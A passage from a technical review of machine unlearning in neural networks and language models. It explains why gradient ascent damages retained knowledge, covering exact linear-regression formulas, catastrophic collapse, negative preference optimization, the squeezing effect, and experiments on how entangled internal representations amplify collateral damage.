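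### The exact case of linear regression

In linear regression, the higher-order terms don't exist, so the effect of ascent has an exact formula. Dolgova and Stich consider a model that must forget one data point. The model predicts an outcome y from a list of input values x as x · θ, and its loss is the squared error (x · θ − y)².

Let x_f be the input of the deleted point and r_f the model's current error on it. The gradient of the loss is 2r_f x_f, which is always a multiple of x_f. Every ascent step therefore moves the weights along x_f and in no other direction. The prediction at another point x_q changes by:

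2ηr_f(x_q · x_f)

The change at a point is proportional to the dot product of its input and x_f, so a point whose input is perpendicular to x_f is unaffected.

Each step also multiplies the error on the deleted point by 1 + 2η‖x_f‖², where ‖x_f‖ is the length of x_f. The next step is then larger than the last. If e_f was the error before unlearning, the total change in the prediction at x_q after T steps is:

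e_f × (x_q · x_f)/‖x_f‖² × [(1 + 2η‖x_f‖²)^T − 1]

Suppose all inputs have length 1, η is 0.05 and e_f is 0.2. After ten steps, the error on the deleted point has risen to about 0.52. The prediction has moved by 0.29 on a point whose inner product with the deleted point is 0.9, and by 0.03 on a point whose inner product is 0.1. If the model had predicted both correctly beforehand, their squared errors are now 0.082 and 0.001. The loss on the first point is 81 times as large because its inner product is nine times as large and the loss is squared.

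Dolgova and Stich's proposition makes this precise, using a model retrained without the deleted point as the reference. For any retained point x_q, the expected extra squared error is:

(x_q · x_f)² × c × σ² + a remainder of order 1/n

Here σ² is the variance of the noise in the outcomes and n is the number of data points. The factor c depends on the number of steps, the learning rate and the deleted point, but not on x_q, so differences between retained points come from the inner product, apart from the remainder.

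The result rests on the assumptions that the outcomes are a linear function of the inputs plus independent Gaussian noise, and that the inputs come from a Gaussian distribution that varies in every direction. There must also be more data points than input dimensions, and both the original and retrained models must be exact least-squares fits. In simulations that met these conditions, with 5,000 training points and ten input dimensions, the extra error grew with alignment as predicted.

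The square in the proposition comes from the squared error on concept B. If the prediction at x_q moves by m and its original error was e_q, the squared error changes by 2me_q + m², where 2me_q is the slope term from the Taylor expansion and m² is the curvature term. Averaged over the noise in the data, the slope term shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so in a large dataset almost all of the expected damage comes from curvature. For an individual retained point, though, the slope term can still be large and have either sign.

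Dolgova and Stich also analyse random labelling, a related method that trains a classifier on arbitrary labels for the forget set. When the forget set has several points, as in most unlearning requests, the effect on x_q depends on how much of x_q can be written as a weighted sum of their inputs. There is also some shrinkage if training pulls the weights towards zero. If the engineer trains on all the retained data at the same time, the model eventually matches the retrained one on the retained points, but it can still differ on new points that resemble the deleted ones. The same pattern appeared in the Challenger experiment, which used a different model and method.

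So whether harm is unavoidable depends on the data. *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) studies training examples that are nearly perpendicular to each other, as random points in very high-dimensional spaces tend to be. It proves that one ascent step of the right size unlearns successfully in linear models and small networks, and describes a setting where performance on new data doesn't drop.

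*Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025) examines the opposite case, where the forget and retain sets are statistically dependent. Even a simple correlation can make ascent fail. In logistic regression, alternating between ascent on the forget set and descent on the retain set can move a model progressively further from the retrained one. Natural language seems closer to this case, because two English passages on unrelated subjects still share grammar and common words. Bu and colleagues note that forgetting one passage may also mean losing some general knowledge of grammar.

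### From inputs to internal representations

A deep network isn't a linear function of its input, so an inner product between two photographs or two sentences means little by itself. But each layer multiplies a list of incoming numbers, its activations, by a matrix of weights. During training, the layer also receives an error signal, which says how its output should change to alter the loss. The gradient for that layer's weights is the product of the two. Wang and colleagues and Ding and colleagues both use the identity that follows, here for two examples 1 and 2:

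g₁ · g₂ = Σ (a₁ · a₂)(δ₁ · δ₂), summed over layers

In each layer, a stands for the activations and δ for the error signal. For passages of text, the sum also runs over every pair of token positions.

By the identity, interference between two passages depends on both their activations and their error signals, so passages with nearly identical activations interfere strongly only if their error signals also overlap. If the overlap is 0.8 for the activations and −0.5 for the error signals, the product is −0.4, and ascent on one passage lowers the loss on the other. If the model already predicts the second passage almost perfectly, that passage's error signal is close to zero, and the first-order term nearly vanishes however similar the activations are.

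Dolgova and Stich measure similarity using the activations just before the network's final layer. The final layer is linear in these activations, so it is the part of the network most like linear regression. But unlearning also changes the earlier layers, so the proposition doesn't guarantee anything about the whole network.

### Experiments on image classifiers

Their main experiments used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and ResNet-56, a standard image classifier. They deleted half of the training photographs of couches, ran gradient ascent on the deleted ones, and compared the result with a model retrained on everything else. They then repeated the experiment with five randomly chosen classes, and with 90% of the couches deleted. The table gives the retrained model's accuracy, then the unlearned model's, averaged over five runs.

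| Deleted photographs | All retained photographs (%) | Retained photographs of the same class (%) | Deleted photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Couch, half | 99.9 / 98.6 | 99.7 / 66.6 | 47.4 / 68.6 |
| Oak tree, half | 99.9 / 95.5 | 98.9 / 64.4 | 61.1 / 65.0 |
| Apple, half | 99.8 / 95.5 | 99.7 / 71.0 | 79.3 / 67.4 |
| Hamster, half | 99.9 / 97.9 | 100.0 / 69.3 | 72.7 / 65.1 |
| Road, half | 99.8 / 97.0 | 100.0 / 72.2 | 86.1 / 66.3 |
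| Shark, half | 99.8 / 96.6 | 99.7 / 56.6 | 54.9 / 62.9 |
| Couch, 90% | 99.9 / 94.8 | 98.8 / 32.4 | 17.2 / 24.8 |

In the first row, the unlearned model lost 1.3 points of accuracy overall but 33.1 points on the couches it should have kept. Its accuracy on new photographs of couches was also 18.6 points below the retrained model's. Yet it still recognised more of the deleted couches than the retrained model did, so forgetting too thoroughly didn't cause the damage.

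In every experiment, the unlearned model's accuracy on the retained photographs of the class was within eight points of its accuracy on the deleted ones (last two columns), so ascent affected the two groups almost equally. The retrained models classified nearly all the retained photographs correctly, having trained on them, but were less accurate on the deleted ones, which they had not seen in training.

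As with the MNIST digits, the unlearned model differed most from the retrained one on the photographs most similar to the forget set. Dolgova and Stich attribute much of this to unsuitable targets. Ascent pushes the model away from the right answer on a deleted photograph, but a retrained model would often still get it right. They propose training a small model on the nearest retained photographs and using its predictions as targets for the deleted ones. This kept accuracy on the retained couches at 97.4% in the first experiment.

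Results on another dataset fit the theory less well. The researchers deleted photographs of the digit nine from SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, and used a small vision transformer. With half of the nines deleted, ascent at the chosen settings had no visible effect on training accuracy, and the model still recognised all the nines, both deleted and retained. With 90% deleted, its accuracy on all retained photographs fell to 54.0%, compared with 100% for the retrained model, and its accuracy on the retained nines fell to 36.3%. The results varied widely between runs. Accuracy fell more on the nines than on average, but the damage spread far beyond them, which a calculation for small steps would not have predicted.

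One of their checks measures interference directly by applying a single ascent step to a copy of the original model and recording how much accuracy each similarity group loses. The most similar photographs lose the most. Because the check uses the model's actual behaviour, it captures curvature and all the higher-order effects of that step. But it covers only one step, and with the two-weight model it would rank A as more vulnerable than B.

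## Why continued gradient ascent damages the whole model

A few steps of gradient ascent can badly harm some concepts and leave others almost untouched. With more steps, the model starts to fail at nearly everything, including subjects unrelated to the forget set. Zhang and colleagues named this catastrophic collapse. The early, uneven harm depends on how each concept's gradient and curvature line up with the update. Collapse happens because the updates stay strong after the model has forgotten the target, and because they change parts of the model that every concept needs.

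### The gradient grows as the fact disappears

Before it produces probabilities, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the total. If z_y is the logit of the correct token and p is its probability, the loss on that token is:

−log p = −z_y + log Σ exp(z_j), summed over all tokens j

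The derivative of the loss with respect to the correct token's logit, z_y, is p − 1, where p is the token's probability. In ordinary training, the derivative shrinks in size as p rises, from 0.99 when p is 0.01 to 0.1 when p is 0.9. Gradient ascent lowers p, so if it starts from a fact whose correct token has a probability of 0.9, the derivative is almost ten times as large by the time the probability has fallen to 0.01.

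The gradient with respect to the logit has size 1 − p, so it grows toward 1 as p falls but never exceeds 1. Some papers describe this growth as explosive because the derivative of the loss with respect to p itself is −1/p, which is −100 when p is 0.01. But p changes with the logit at a rate of only p(1 − p), and multiplying the two derivatives gives a size of 1 − p.

A model that chooses between two answers, and whose only parameter is their log-odds, shows the effect. If the correct answer starts at a probability of 0.9 and the learning rate is 0.1, its probability is still 0.82 after 50 steps of gradient ascent. It falls to 0.5 after about 100 steps in total, to 0.1 after another 30, and to 0.01 after another 25. By then there is almost nothing left to forget, but each further step still raises the loss by about 0.1.

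In a full model, this growing error signal feeds into the forget gradient, and first-order interference with any other concept is proportional to that gradient. Adam's steps wouldn't grow tenfold, because Adam divides by the recent size of the gradient, but they wouldn't shrink either. Passages the model already predicts poorly would also contribute more to each batch's gradient than passages it still predicts well.

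### Collapse on TOFU

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues documented collapse in a Llama-2-7B-chat model they had fine-tuned on TOFU's 200 invented authors. They tried to make the model forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. They measured general performance with a score called model utility, and forgetting with the p-value of a statistical test that compared the unlearned model with one retrained without those authors. A p-value above 0.05 meant that the test found no significant difference between the two.

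When the model had to forget 5% of the authors, ascent quickly drove utility to zero. Forget quality rose briefly, then fell too. A retrained model still writes fluent sentences, with wrong details, about an author it has never read about, so a model that writes gibberish doesn't resemble it.

With only two authors to forget, forget quality peaked at the sixth gradient step and then declined sharply. With 10 or 20 authors, it never reached 0.05. Adding ordinary training on a retain set didn't prevent this pattern. Stopping early could help, but the right step varied from case to case, and Zhang and colleagues could find no rule for choosing it.

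For logistic regression, the distance between the current weights and the original ones provably grows in proportion to the number of ascent steps. The proof requires at least as many input dimensions as forget points, and forget inputs that are nearly perpendicular to one another.

The theorem explains why the weights never settle, but not why the model fails on unrelated concepts. As in linear regression, an input perpendicular to all the forget inputs would keep its original prediction no matter how long training continued. For a whole language model to collapse, the forget set must also have something in common with nearly everything else the model does.

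### Negative preference optimization

Zhang and colleagues proposed negative preference optimization, or NPO, to slow the divergence. It multiplies each example's ascent gradient by a weight:

W = 2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β)

Here p is the current model's probability for the whole answer, p₀ is the original model's, and β is a setting that the engineer chooses. The weight starts at 1 and falls towards zero as the answer becomes less likely. A smaller β makes it fall more slowly. The table shows a one-token answer whose probability starts at 0.9, with β set to 1.

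| Probability of the answer | Push under ascent | NPO weight | Push under NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Under the same conditions, the distance from the original weights now grows logarithmically with the number of steps, far more slowly than before.

On TOFU, only NPO and its variants reached a forget quality above 0.05 when forgetting 5% of the authors. At 10%, only the variant with retain training did so while keeping most of the model's utility. With a heavier weight on the retain loss, it could forget 90% of the authors. Retain training improved both forgetting and utility, up to a point. Zhang and colleagues suspect that it preserves sentence patterns while NPO removes particular facts, which brings the model closer to a retrained one.

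Smaller steps may not explain all of the benefit. The experiments used AdamW, which Zhang and colleagues note is insensitive to the overall scale of the loss. Some of the benefit therefore probably came from how the weights shifted the balance between examples, and between the forget and retain terms.

Later results were more mixed. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested NPO on TOFU with three Llama models, adding retain training to every method. With 10% of the authors to forget, NPO reduced the smallest model's utility from 0.71 to 0.58, but the largest model's only from 0.73 to 0.70. GradDiff reduced them to 0.56 and 0.55. With 5% to forget, however, the largest model scored 0.57 under NPO and 0.62 under GradDiff. The NPO model had forgotten more in that run, so the scores aren't fully comparable, but NPO doesn't always preserve performance better than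 GradDiff.

They also found that NPO often suppressed the wording of an answer but left the fact in place. One question was which language an invented novelist wrote in. After unlearning, the probability of the original answer had fallen from 0.98 to 0.06, but the model still replied that she mainly wrote in English.

### Where the lost probability goes

The probabilities of all possible answers must add up to 1, so lowering one raises at least one other. When training pushes down an unlikely answer, probability tends to move towards the answer the model already rated highest and away from most of the others. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) calls this the squeezing effect.

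The effect follows from the derivatives of the loss. An ascent step lowers the correct token's logit by η(1 − p), where η is the learning rate and p is the correct token's probability. It raises every other token's logit by η times that token's probability, so the logit of the most likely alternative increases the most. In the table, the target is "Canberra" as the capital of Australia, and the step changes the logits directly with a learning rate of 1.

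| Answer | One step early in unlearning | One step late in unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.80 → 0.75 | 0.05 → 0.01 |
| Sydney | 0.10 → 0.13 | 0.80 → 0.91 |
| Melbourne | 0.06 → 0.07 | 0.10 → 0.06 |
| Perth | 0.04 → 0.05 | 0.05 → 0.03 |

Early on, all three alternatives gain probability. Later, Sydney takes nearly all of it, and Melbourne and Perth lose almost half of theirs, although neither was a target of unlearning. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) states as general results that the most likely alternative always gains and that the squeezing gets stronger as the suppressed answer becomes less likely. *SPS* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, extends the argument from single tokens to whole sequences.

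Other prompts use the same weights, so the effect can spread beyond the one prompt. According to *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, the effect can explain a known problem with direct preference optimization, a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. If training goes on too long, even the better answers become less likely.

Li, Wang and colleagues looked for squeezing during unlearning by sampling responses from the original model, grouping them by likelihood, and tracking each group's probability. At first, both ascent and NPO made the most likely responses even more likely. These responses were also the closest in meaning to the original answers, which fits the rephrasing the researchers had observed. The pattern lasted under NPO but eventually broke down under ascent. One model trained with ascent answered a question about an author's parents by repeating the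 word "always", which counted as a complete success on every standard forgetting score.

Squeezing explains the rephrasing better than it explains the gibberish, because "always" is an unlikely first choice for describing anyone's parents. The most likely word can change during a run, though. Ascent lowers the probability of the common words in the forget set as well as the names and facts, so a word that seldom appears there could become the most likely and then gain probability with every step. That would produce this kind of repetition, but the experiment doesn't show whether this happened.

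### When forget and retain data overlap

In the simplest case that *Ascent Fails to Forget* analyses, every training example supports the same prediction, and the model must forget one in ten examples. Retraining on the rest would give practically the same model. If unlearning instead combines ascent on the average forget loss with descent on the average retain loss, the two cancel exactly, leaving only the usual penalty that pulls weights towards zero. With a penalty strength of 0.1, the paper's formulas give a weight of about 1.75 for both the original and the retrained model. The combined method drives the weight to 0, so the model can only guess.

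The examples in a random forget set are new data to a model retrained without them, so its accuracy on them should match its accuracy on a test set. The paper bounds the chance of a gap of five points or more at under 1.4% for 1,000 random photographs. Pushing accuracy on the forget set far below test accuracy therefore moves the model away from the retrained one.

The experiments used ResNet-9, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. They compared 100 unlearned models with 100 retrained ones. Most settings either barely changed the model or broke it, but the outcome also depended on the data being unlearned.

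The researchers chose some forget sets using an influence matrix, which records how much each training example affects the model's prediction on each other example. Its first principal component is the pattern that accounts for most of this influence. When the forget set consisted of photographs along that component, no run showed any sign of unlearning. When the photographs were random, some ascent runs moved closer to the retrained models on the forget set, but they did substantial damage elsewhere.

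The paper's intuition for the difference is that photographs along the top component lie in the directions to which the model's predictions are most sensitive, so making the model worse on them shifts its decisions everywhere. Random photographs spread the effect over many weaker directions. Results for the second component fit this explanation less well. Some runs that combined ascent with descent unlearned those photographs without breaking the model, although removing this 0.2% of the data took about a quarter of the compute needed for full retraining.

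The paper also suggests measuring how strongly the forget and retain sets can influence each other, then testing whether ascent fails more often as that influence increases. This measure might identify a dangerous forget set in advance, but it wouldn't show which concepts would be damaged.

A few ascent runs seemed to work without doing any harm when the model had to forget just ten random photographs, but the paper calls this the "Ascent Forgets Illusion". To reproduce such a run, an engineer would need the right learning rate and stopping point, which the researchers could identify only by comparing the results with retrained models. Zhang and colleagues also needed a retrained model to recognise their sixth step as the peak. Different examples reach the right level of forgetting at different times, so no single stopping point suits them all.

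### Losing the concept and losing the sentence

*Forget the Token and Pixel* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies how ascent damages a model's handling of the ordinary words and grammar in a forget set, in models that process both text and images. The paper distinguishes conceptual knowledge, such as who Donald Trump is, from natural knowledge, which is the ability to produce a coherent sentence or a plausible picture.

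They measured conceptual and natural knowledge on the unlearning text itself. In one sentence, "The main person depicted in this picture is President Donald Trump," the probabilities of the words naming him represented conceptual knowledge, and those of the other words represented natural knowledge. As ascent continued, the probabilities of "The" and "main" fell along with those of his name. Their example of a collapsed model outputs one word over and over.

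The natural-knowledge score is a crude measure of coherence. Each word contributes −1/log p, so a word with probability 0.99 counts about ten times as much as one with probability 0.9, and a few near-certain words can dominate the total. The score also covers only the forget sentences, so it doesn't directly show whether the model can write about anything else.

Separate tests did check that, and the table shows their results for forgetting Trump. It compares ascent on whole sentences with the researchers' method, which uses ascent only on the words that name the target and ordinary training on the rest. Specificity measures performance on knowledge other than the target, and diversity measures how varied the model's vocabulary is. Higher is better in every column.

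| Model | Forgetting, ascent / their method | Specificity, ascent / their method | Diversity, ascent / their method |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | 36.3 / 95.3 | 0.3 / 27.4 | 6.3 / 97.4 |
| LLaVA-13B | 24.7 / 87.4 | 29.5 / 29.0 | 74.5 / 97.2 |
| Qwen-VL | 12.0 / 94.0 | 17.6 / 27.4 | 95.9 / 97.4 |
| Phi3 | 82.0 / 96.0 | 0.9 / 28.7 | 7.5 / 97.8 |

LLaVA-7B and Phi3 had collapsed. They used very few different words and scored almost nothing on knowledge unrelated to Trump. Qwen-VL's vocabulary stayed as varied as before, but its specificity score was well below the one it got with the other method. It could apparently still write normally but had lost knowledge about other things. LLaVA-13B kept its other knowledge, though its output became more repetitive. Repetitive output and loss of other knowledge can therefore occur separately, and a test of fluency alone would have missed most of the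 damage to Qwen-VL.

The selective method's better results suggest that ascent on ordinary words causes much of the collapse, but they don't prove it, because the method also trains the model to keep those words, which could repair damage from other sources. *Visual-Guided Key-Token Regularization for Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026) describes the same problem on another dataset, where ascent on whole answers made a model predict ungrammatical phrases such as "This am".

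Image generators collapse in a similar way. Li, Zhang and colleagues applied ascent to Stable Diffusion using four pictures of a tench, a freshwater fish. After 16 steps, the model no longer drew tench, but its pictures of other things had also become much worse. Those pictures scored 367.6 on a standard measure of image quality where lower is better, compared with 72.3 for the method that spared the background.

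### What collapse does to a ranking

A vulnerability score predicts which concepts a particular update will damage more than others. Once the model has collapsed, all concepts are damaged, and the remaining differences between them may have little to do with the update.

Suppose gradient ascent continues until the model gives the same probability to each of the 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary, whatever the prompt. Its perplexity is then 50,000 on every passage. If its perplexity was originally 4 on chemistry and 20 on poetry, it has risen by a factor of 12,500 on chemistry and 2,500 on poetry. Chemistry appears five times as damaged as poetry, whether the forget set was about viruses or Harry Potter. The original perplexities alone are therefore enough to predict this ranking perfectly.

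Accuracy has the same problem. A collapsed model scores about 25% on four-option questions in every subject, so the subjects with the highest accuracy before the collapse show the largest drops. Real collapsed models assign more probability to particular words instead of spreading it equally over all tokens, so their rankings won't follow these calculations exactly. Nobody appears to have tested a vulnerability score on collapsed models, but there is little reason to expect one to work.

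A fair test of a ranking therefore has to stop before the model collapses. A fixed number of steps doesn't ensure this, because the same number may have little effect with one forget set and continue well past collapse with another. Zhang and colleagues' peak at the sixth step suggests that a ranking may be useful only for a very short period.

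## Concepts that share internal representations

Before a model collapses, gradient ascent harms some concepts much more than others. The usual explanation is entanglement, meaning that the model uses the same neurons, directions or weights for several concepts. Researchers relied on this explanation for years before the first controlled experiment to test it was published in 2026. The results support the explanation but don't rule out others.

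### Neurons, directions and superposition

Each position in a layer's list of activations is a neuron. Many neurons respond to several unrelated subjects, such as chemistry and poetry, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic.

Two concepts can share neurons without interfering. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents chemistry as (1, 1) and poetry as (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both subjects, but the two directions, meaning the particular combinations of neurons, have a dot product of zero. If ascent changes the next layer's weights along the chemistry direction, that layer's response to poetry stays the same. Interference therefore depends on whether the directions overlap.

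Some overlap is unavoidable when a layer represents more features than it has neurons. A feature can be anything about the text that the model represents, such as its topic or the grammatical role of a word. Two neurons allow only two perpendicular directions, so a third feature must overlap with at least one of the others. Three evenly spaced features could lie at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and the dot product of any two is −0.5. An update that changes the next layer's response to one feature by 1.0 therefore changes its response to each of the others by −0.5. Representing more features than there are neurons is called superposition, and Elhage and colleagues studied it in small networks in 2022.

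In large layers, the overlaps can be far smaller. Two random directions of length 1 in a layer of 4,096 neurons typically have a dot product of about 0.016 in magnitude. Such a layer can hold many more than 4,096 features with little interference between any two, as long as only a few are active at once.

Concepts can also overlap because they are related. Text about viruses and text about vaccines both involve cells and proteins, and a model may use the same directions for both. When concepts overlap in this way, unlearning one should mostly harm related concepts. With superposition, unlearning could also harm an unrelated concept whose direction happens to lie close to the target's, and comparing texts about the two concepts would not reveal the risk. Most of the evidence concerns related concepts, so it is unclear how much collateral damage superposition causes.

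### From shared parts to damage

The argument that entanglement causes collateral damage has three premises:

- the target and another concept use some of the same neurons, directions or weights;
- gradient ascent on the target changes those shared parts;
- the change makes the model worse at the other concept.

There is good evidence that hazardous and ordinary biology share internal representations. *RepSelect* recorded the activations of Llama-3.1-8B on hazardous biology facts and found their principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. The 50 strongest directions also accounted for 36.4% of the variation on ordinary web text about biology. Translating these directions into vocabulary gave broad terms such as "virus" and "outbreaks", and common words such as "the" and "in". The weaker directions responded to much more specific material, such as a particular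 strain of rotavirus.

Ordinary biology depends heavily on the strongest directions, but they also do much to distinguish hazardous text from ordinary text. The hazardous text varied about four times as much as the ordinary text along those directions, compared with about 1.3 times along the weakest ones. *RepSelect* therefore goes too far in concluding that the strongest directions are not specific to the forget set at all.

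The same paper examined which directions unlearning changes. It looked at the part of GradDiff's weight update that fell within the 400 strongest directions of a smaller Llama model, and found 27% to 37% of that part in the top 50, depending on the layer. If these are shares of squared length, an even spread would have put 12.5% there. Three other unlearning methods also concentrated their updates in these directions.

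Other studies suggest that much of the important change happens near the output. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (Gao, Unal and colleagues, 2026) found that many methods appear to work mainly because the features in the last layer no longer line up with the classifier that uses them. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* tested six methods on language models and found that when forgetting was easy to reverse, the output could collapse while the internal features remained. All concepts share the layers near the output, so this is still a change to shared parts, but a measure of how concepts overlap in the middle of the network might miss it.

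Changing a part of the model that two concepts share can also be harmless or even helpful to the second concept, depending on both concepts' error signals, so evidence that they share it isn't evidence that unlearning one will damage the other.

*RepSelect* tests the link between the strongest directions and broad damage more directly. Its unlearning method filters these directions out of each update. The method could unlearn the target without exceeding the researchers' limit on changes to the model's predictions for ordinary Wikipedia text, but only with the filter in place. The model and data were the same with and without the filter, so changing the strongest directions does seem to cause broad damage.

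### Paris and Madrid

If a model unlearns that the capital of France is Paris, it may also become less likely to say that the capital of Spain is Madrid. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) reports that this accidental unlearning is 84% as strong as the intended unlearning.

But the researchers got the 84% by comparing gradients in Llama-3.2-1B, without unlearning anything. They calculated the gradient of the loss on the answer in each sentence and measured the cosine similarity of the two gradients, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the gradients point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. *RepSelect*, a 2026 follow-up by the same researchers and a third author, presents the figure as "gradient overlap" instead of disruption and makes clear that no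 unlearning took place.

The difference matters because the damage also depends on the lengths of the gradients. If the gradient for Madrid were half as long as the one for Paris, a small ascent step would raise the loss on Madrid by 42% as much as the loss on Paris. A model that already knows Spain's capital very well would have a short gradient for Madrid.

Sondej and Yang compared the Paris sentence with many others. The table gives some of the results.

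| Sentence compared with "The capital of France is Paris" | Cosine similarity (%) |
|---|---|
| The capital of Spain is Madrid | 84 |
| The Paris sentence in German | 54 |
| The Paris sentence in Spanish | 48 |
| The Paris sentence in Russian | 16 |
| The Paris sentence in Portuguese | 4 |
| Salt contains sodium | 10 |
| Diamond contains carbon | 8 |
| The library is quiet | −1 |

The Portuguese sentence's gradient has almost nothing in common with the English one's, even though both sentences state the same fact and end with the same word, "Paris". The sentence about Madrid states a different fact in the same form as the English sentence, and their gradients are very similar. In this model, the form of the sentence seems to affect the gradient more than the fact does. Sondej and Yang point out that German and Spanish use words that look like "is" ("ist" and "es"), but that can't be the whole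 explanation, because they also found overlap between English sentences that didn't use "is".

Sentence form and relation can be shared because much of what the model needs to predict "Paris" isn't specific to France. After reading "The capital of France is", it has to represent that an answer should come next, that the answer should be a city, and that the city should be a capital. All of this applies equally to Spain. Ascent can make "Paris" less likely by weakening the link between France and Paris, the meaning of "capital", or the prediction that an answer follows "is". The gradient combines these changes in whatever proportions lower the probability of "Paris" fastest.

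The overlap can get this high when both the activations and the error signals are similar. For a single layer and a single token, the cosine similarity of two gradients is the similarity of the activations multiplied by the similarity of the error signals, so values of 0.95 and 0.88 would give 0.84. Sondej and Yang found that the activations were very similar across facts and the error signals somewhat less so.

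False statements overlapped much less with the Paris sentence. The main text of the CIR paper describes them as not disrupted, but its appendix describes them as disrupted less, which is the safer reading. A false statement can have the same form as a true one, so wording alone can't explain the 84%, but the error signals might. If the model is confident that Spain's capital is Madrid, the gradient for "The capital of Spain is Rome" would mostly concern the difference between Rome and Madrid, and less of it would concern capitals in general, which is the part it could share with the Paris sentence.

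The researchers also tested where the overlap lies in a weight matrix. They used a third fact, that Italy's capital is Rome, to identify the parts of the Paris update that were likely to harm the Madrid fact, and blocked those parts. Blocking whole rows and columns worked much better than blocking individual weights, cutting the estimated harm to Madrid from 33% to 5% of the effect on a rephrased version of the Paris fact. Each row or column corresponds to one input or output neuron, so the damage seems to depend more on which neurons are updated than on which individual weights are.

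Blocking neurons still didn't separate the facts cleanly. Sondej and Yang attribute this to superposition, since one neuron can help represent both the target and something else, so their unlearning method filters out directions instead.

### Models with different degrees of separation

The capital-city example shows overlapping gradients in one model. To show that entanglement causes damage, researchers need to vary the entanglement and see whether the damage changes with it.

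*What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024), an earlier study, varied the data and measured how much the forget and retain sets overlapped in the original model's internal representations. Every unlearning method tested did worse when the overlap was high, though some were affected much more than others. But the examples also differed between sets, and some might be harder to unlearn for reasons other than overlap.

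*Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* varies the model while keeping the data and unlearning methods the same. The researchers trained six language models, each with 254 million weights, on about 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. Biology articles, about 3.7% of the text, were the target. Articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment formed an adjacent group, which the unlearning methods never trained on. The remaining articles were the retain set.

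The researchers separated biology from the rest with selective gradient masking, which Shilov, Cloud and colleagues designed in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) to make knowledge removable. An engineer reserves a few weights for a subject, trains the model so that the subject's text changes only those weights, and then sets them to zero. The 2026 experiment reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each block of the model. The researchers didn't set these weights to zero after training because they wanted only the separation. The table shows what the masking does to each kind of text.

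| Text | What changes during training | Weights that learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| All biology articles | Gradients for the other weights become zero before the update | Biology weights only |
| A random 10% of the other articles | Biology weights become zero while the model makes its predictions | Other weights only |
| The remaining 90% of the other articles | Nothing | All weights |

The six models used masking for 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of their training. Ordinary training came first, so the 40% model used masking for roughly the last 3,900 of its 9,689 steps. The researchers avoided mixing masked and ordinary steps because even a little early masking can separate a subject strongly. Once some weights specialise in biology, they also tend to absorb biology from articles without a biology label.

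To check that the masking had worked, the researchers averaged each article's final-layer activations and used three statistics to measure how far apart the subjects were. By all three measures, biology moved away from the other subjects as masking increased. Most of the change came between 40% and 60% masking, so biology was less separated in three models and more separated in three others. The retain and adjacent articles also moved apart, even though the masking treated them the same way, but only a third to a quarter as much as the biology and retain articles did.

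Each model then went through three kinds of unlearning:

- Weighted gradient ascent is a form of GradDiff that multiplies each biology token's loss by p^0.1, where p is the token's probability. A token with a probability of 0.01 still gets a weight of 0.63, so the method stays close to ordinary GradDiff.
- Weight divergence regularization trains on the retain set while pushing the weights as far as possible from their original values. It doesn't use the biology text.
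- RMU scrambles the model's activations on biology text and holds them in place on retain text.

The researchers tried four to six settings for each method and ran each setting five times. They stopped a run once its biology loss exceeded that of a model trained without biology articles by more than a small margin, because they attributed any further increase to general degradation. This should have kept catastrophically collapsed models out of the comparison. The table compares the models when the average biology loss had risen by 0.4, which multiplies perplexity by about 1.5.

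| Method | Rise in retain loss, unmasked model relative to the most separated models | Result on adjacent subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times as large | Also about 4 times as large |
| Weight divergence regularization | About 1.3 times as large, with overlapping error ranges | Same order, with overlapping error ranges |
| RMU | About 4 times as large | No clear order |

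The result was clearest with gradient ascent, which damaged the three more separated models less than the other three, and the unmasked model most at every level of forgetting. The pattern was less regular with RMU, since the model with 20% masking did about as well as the most separated ones. RMU also changed the retain loss about a hundredth as much as weight divergence regularization did, so a fourfold difference is small in absolute terms.

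The weak result for weight divergence regularization makes sense if entanglement acts mainly through the forget gradient, because this method never computes one. It moves the weights away from their original values, constrained only by the retain set, so nothing protects biology from damage.

All six models had the same training articles and went through the same unlearning, so neither the text nor the algorithm can explain the differences between them. This improves on the earlier evidence, but the researchers acknowledge that masking may have changed other things besides entanglement.

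One possibility is localization, or how narrowly the knowledge is confined to particular weights. The masking confines biology to a few reserved weights by design, so the more separated models probably also have more localized biology. Those models were also trained to predict other text with the biology weights set to zero. That training might make them less sensitive to damage to those weights, even if their representations overlapped as much as before. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

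Each level of masking also had only one model. The five repetitions reran the unlearning but not the original training, so they don't show how much two models with the same masking would differ by chance. The split between the three more separated and three less separated models is therefore more convincing than the order within either group. All six models are tiny compared with those that companies deploy.

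The main limitation for predicting damage is that the experiment compares models. It shows that ascent against biology does less harm in a model where biology is more separate, but not that the concepts closest to biology within one model are harmed most. The adjacent subjects were harmed more than the retain set, but only the retain set was protected by further training during unlearning.

### Overlapping regions in image generators

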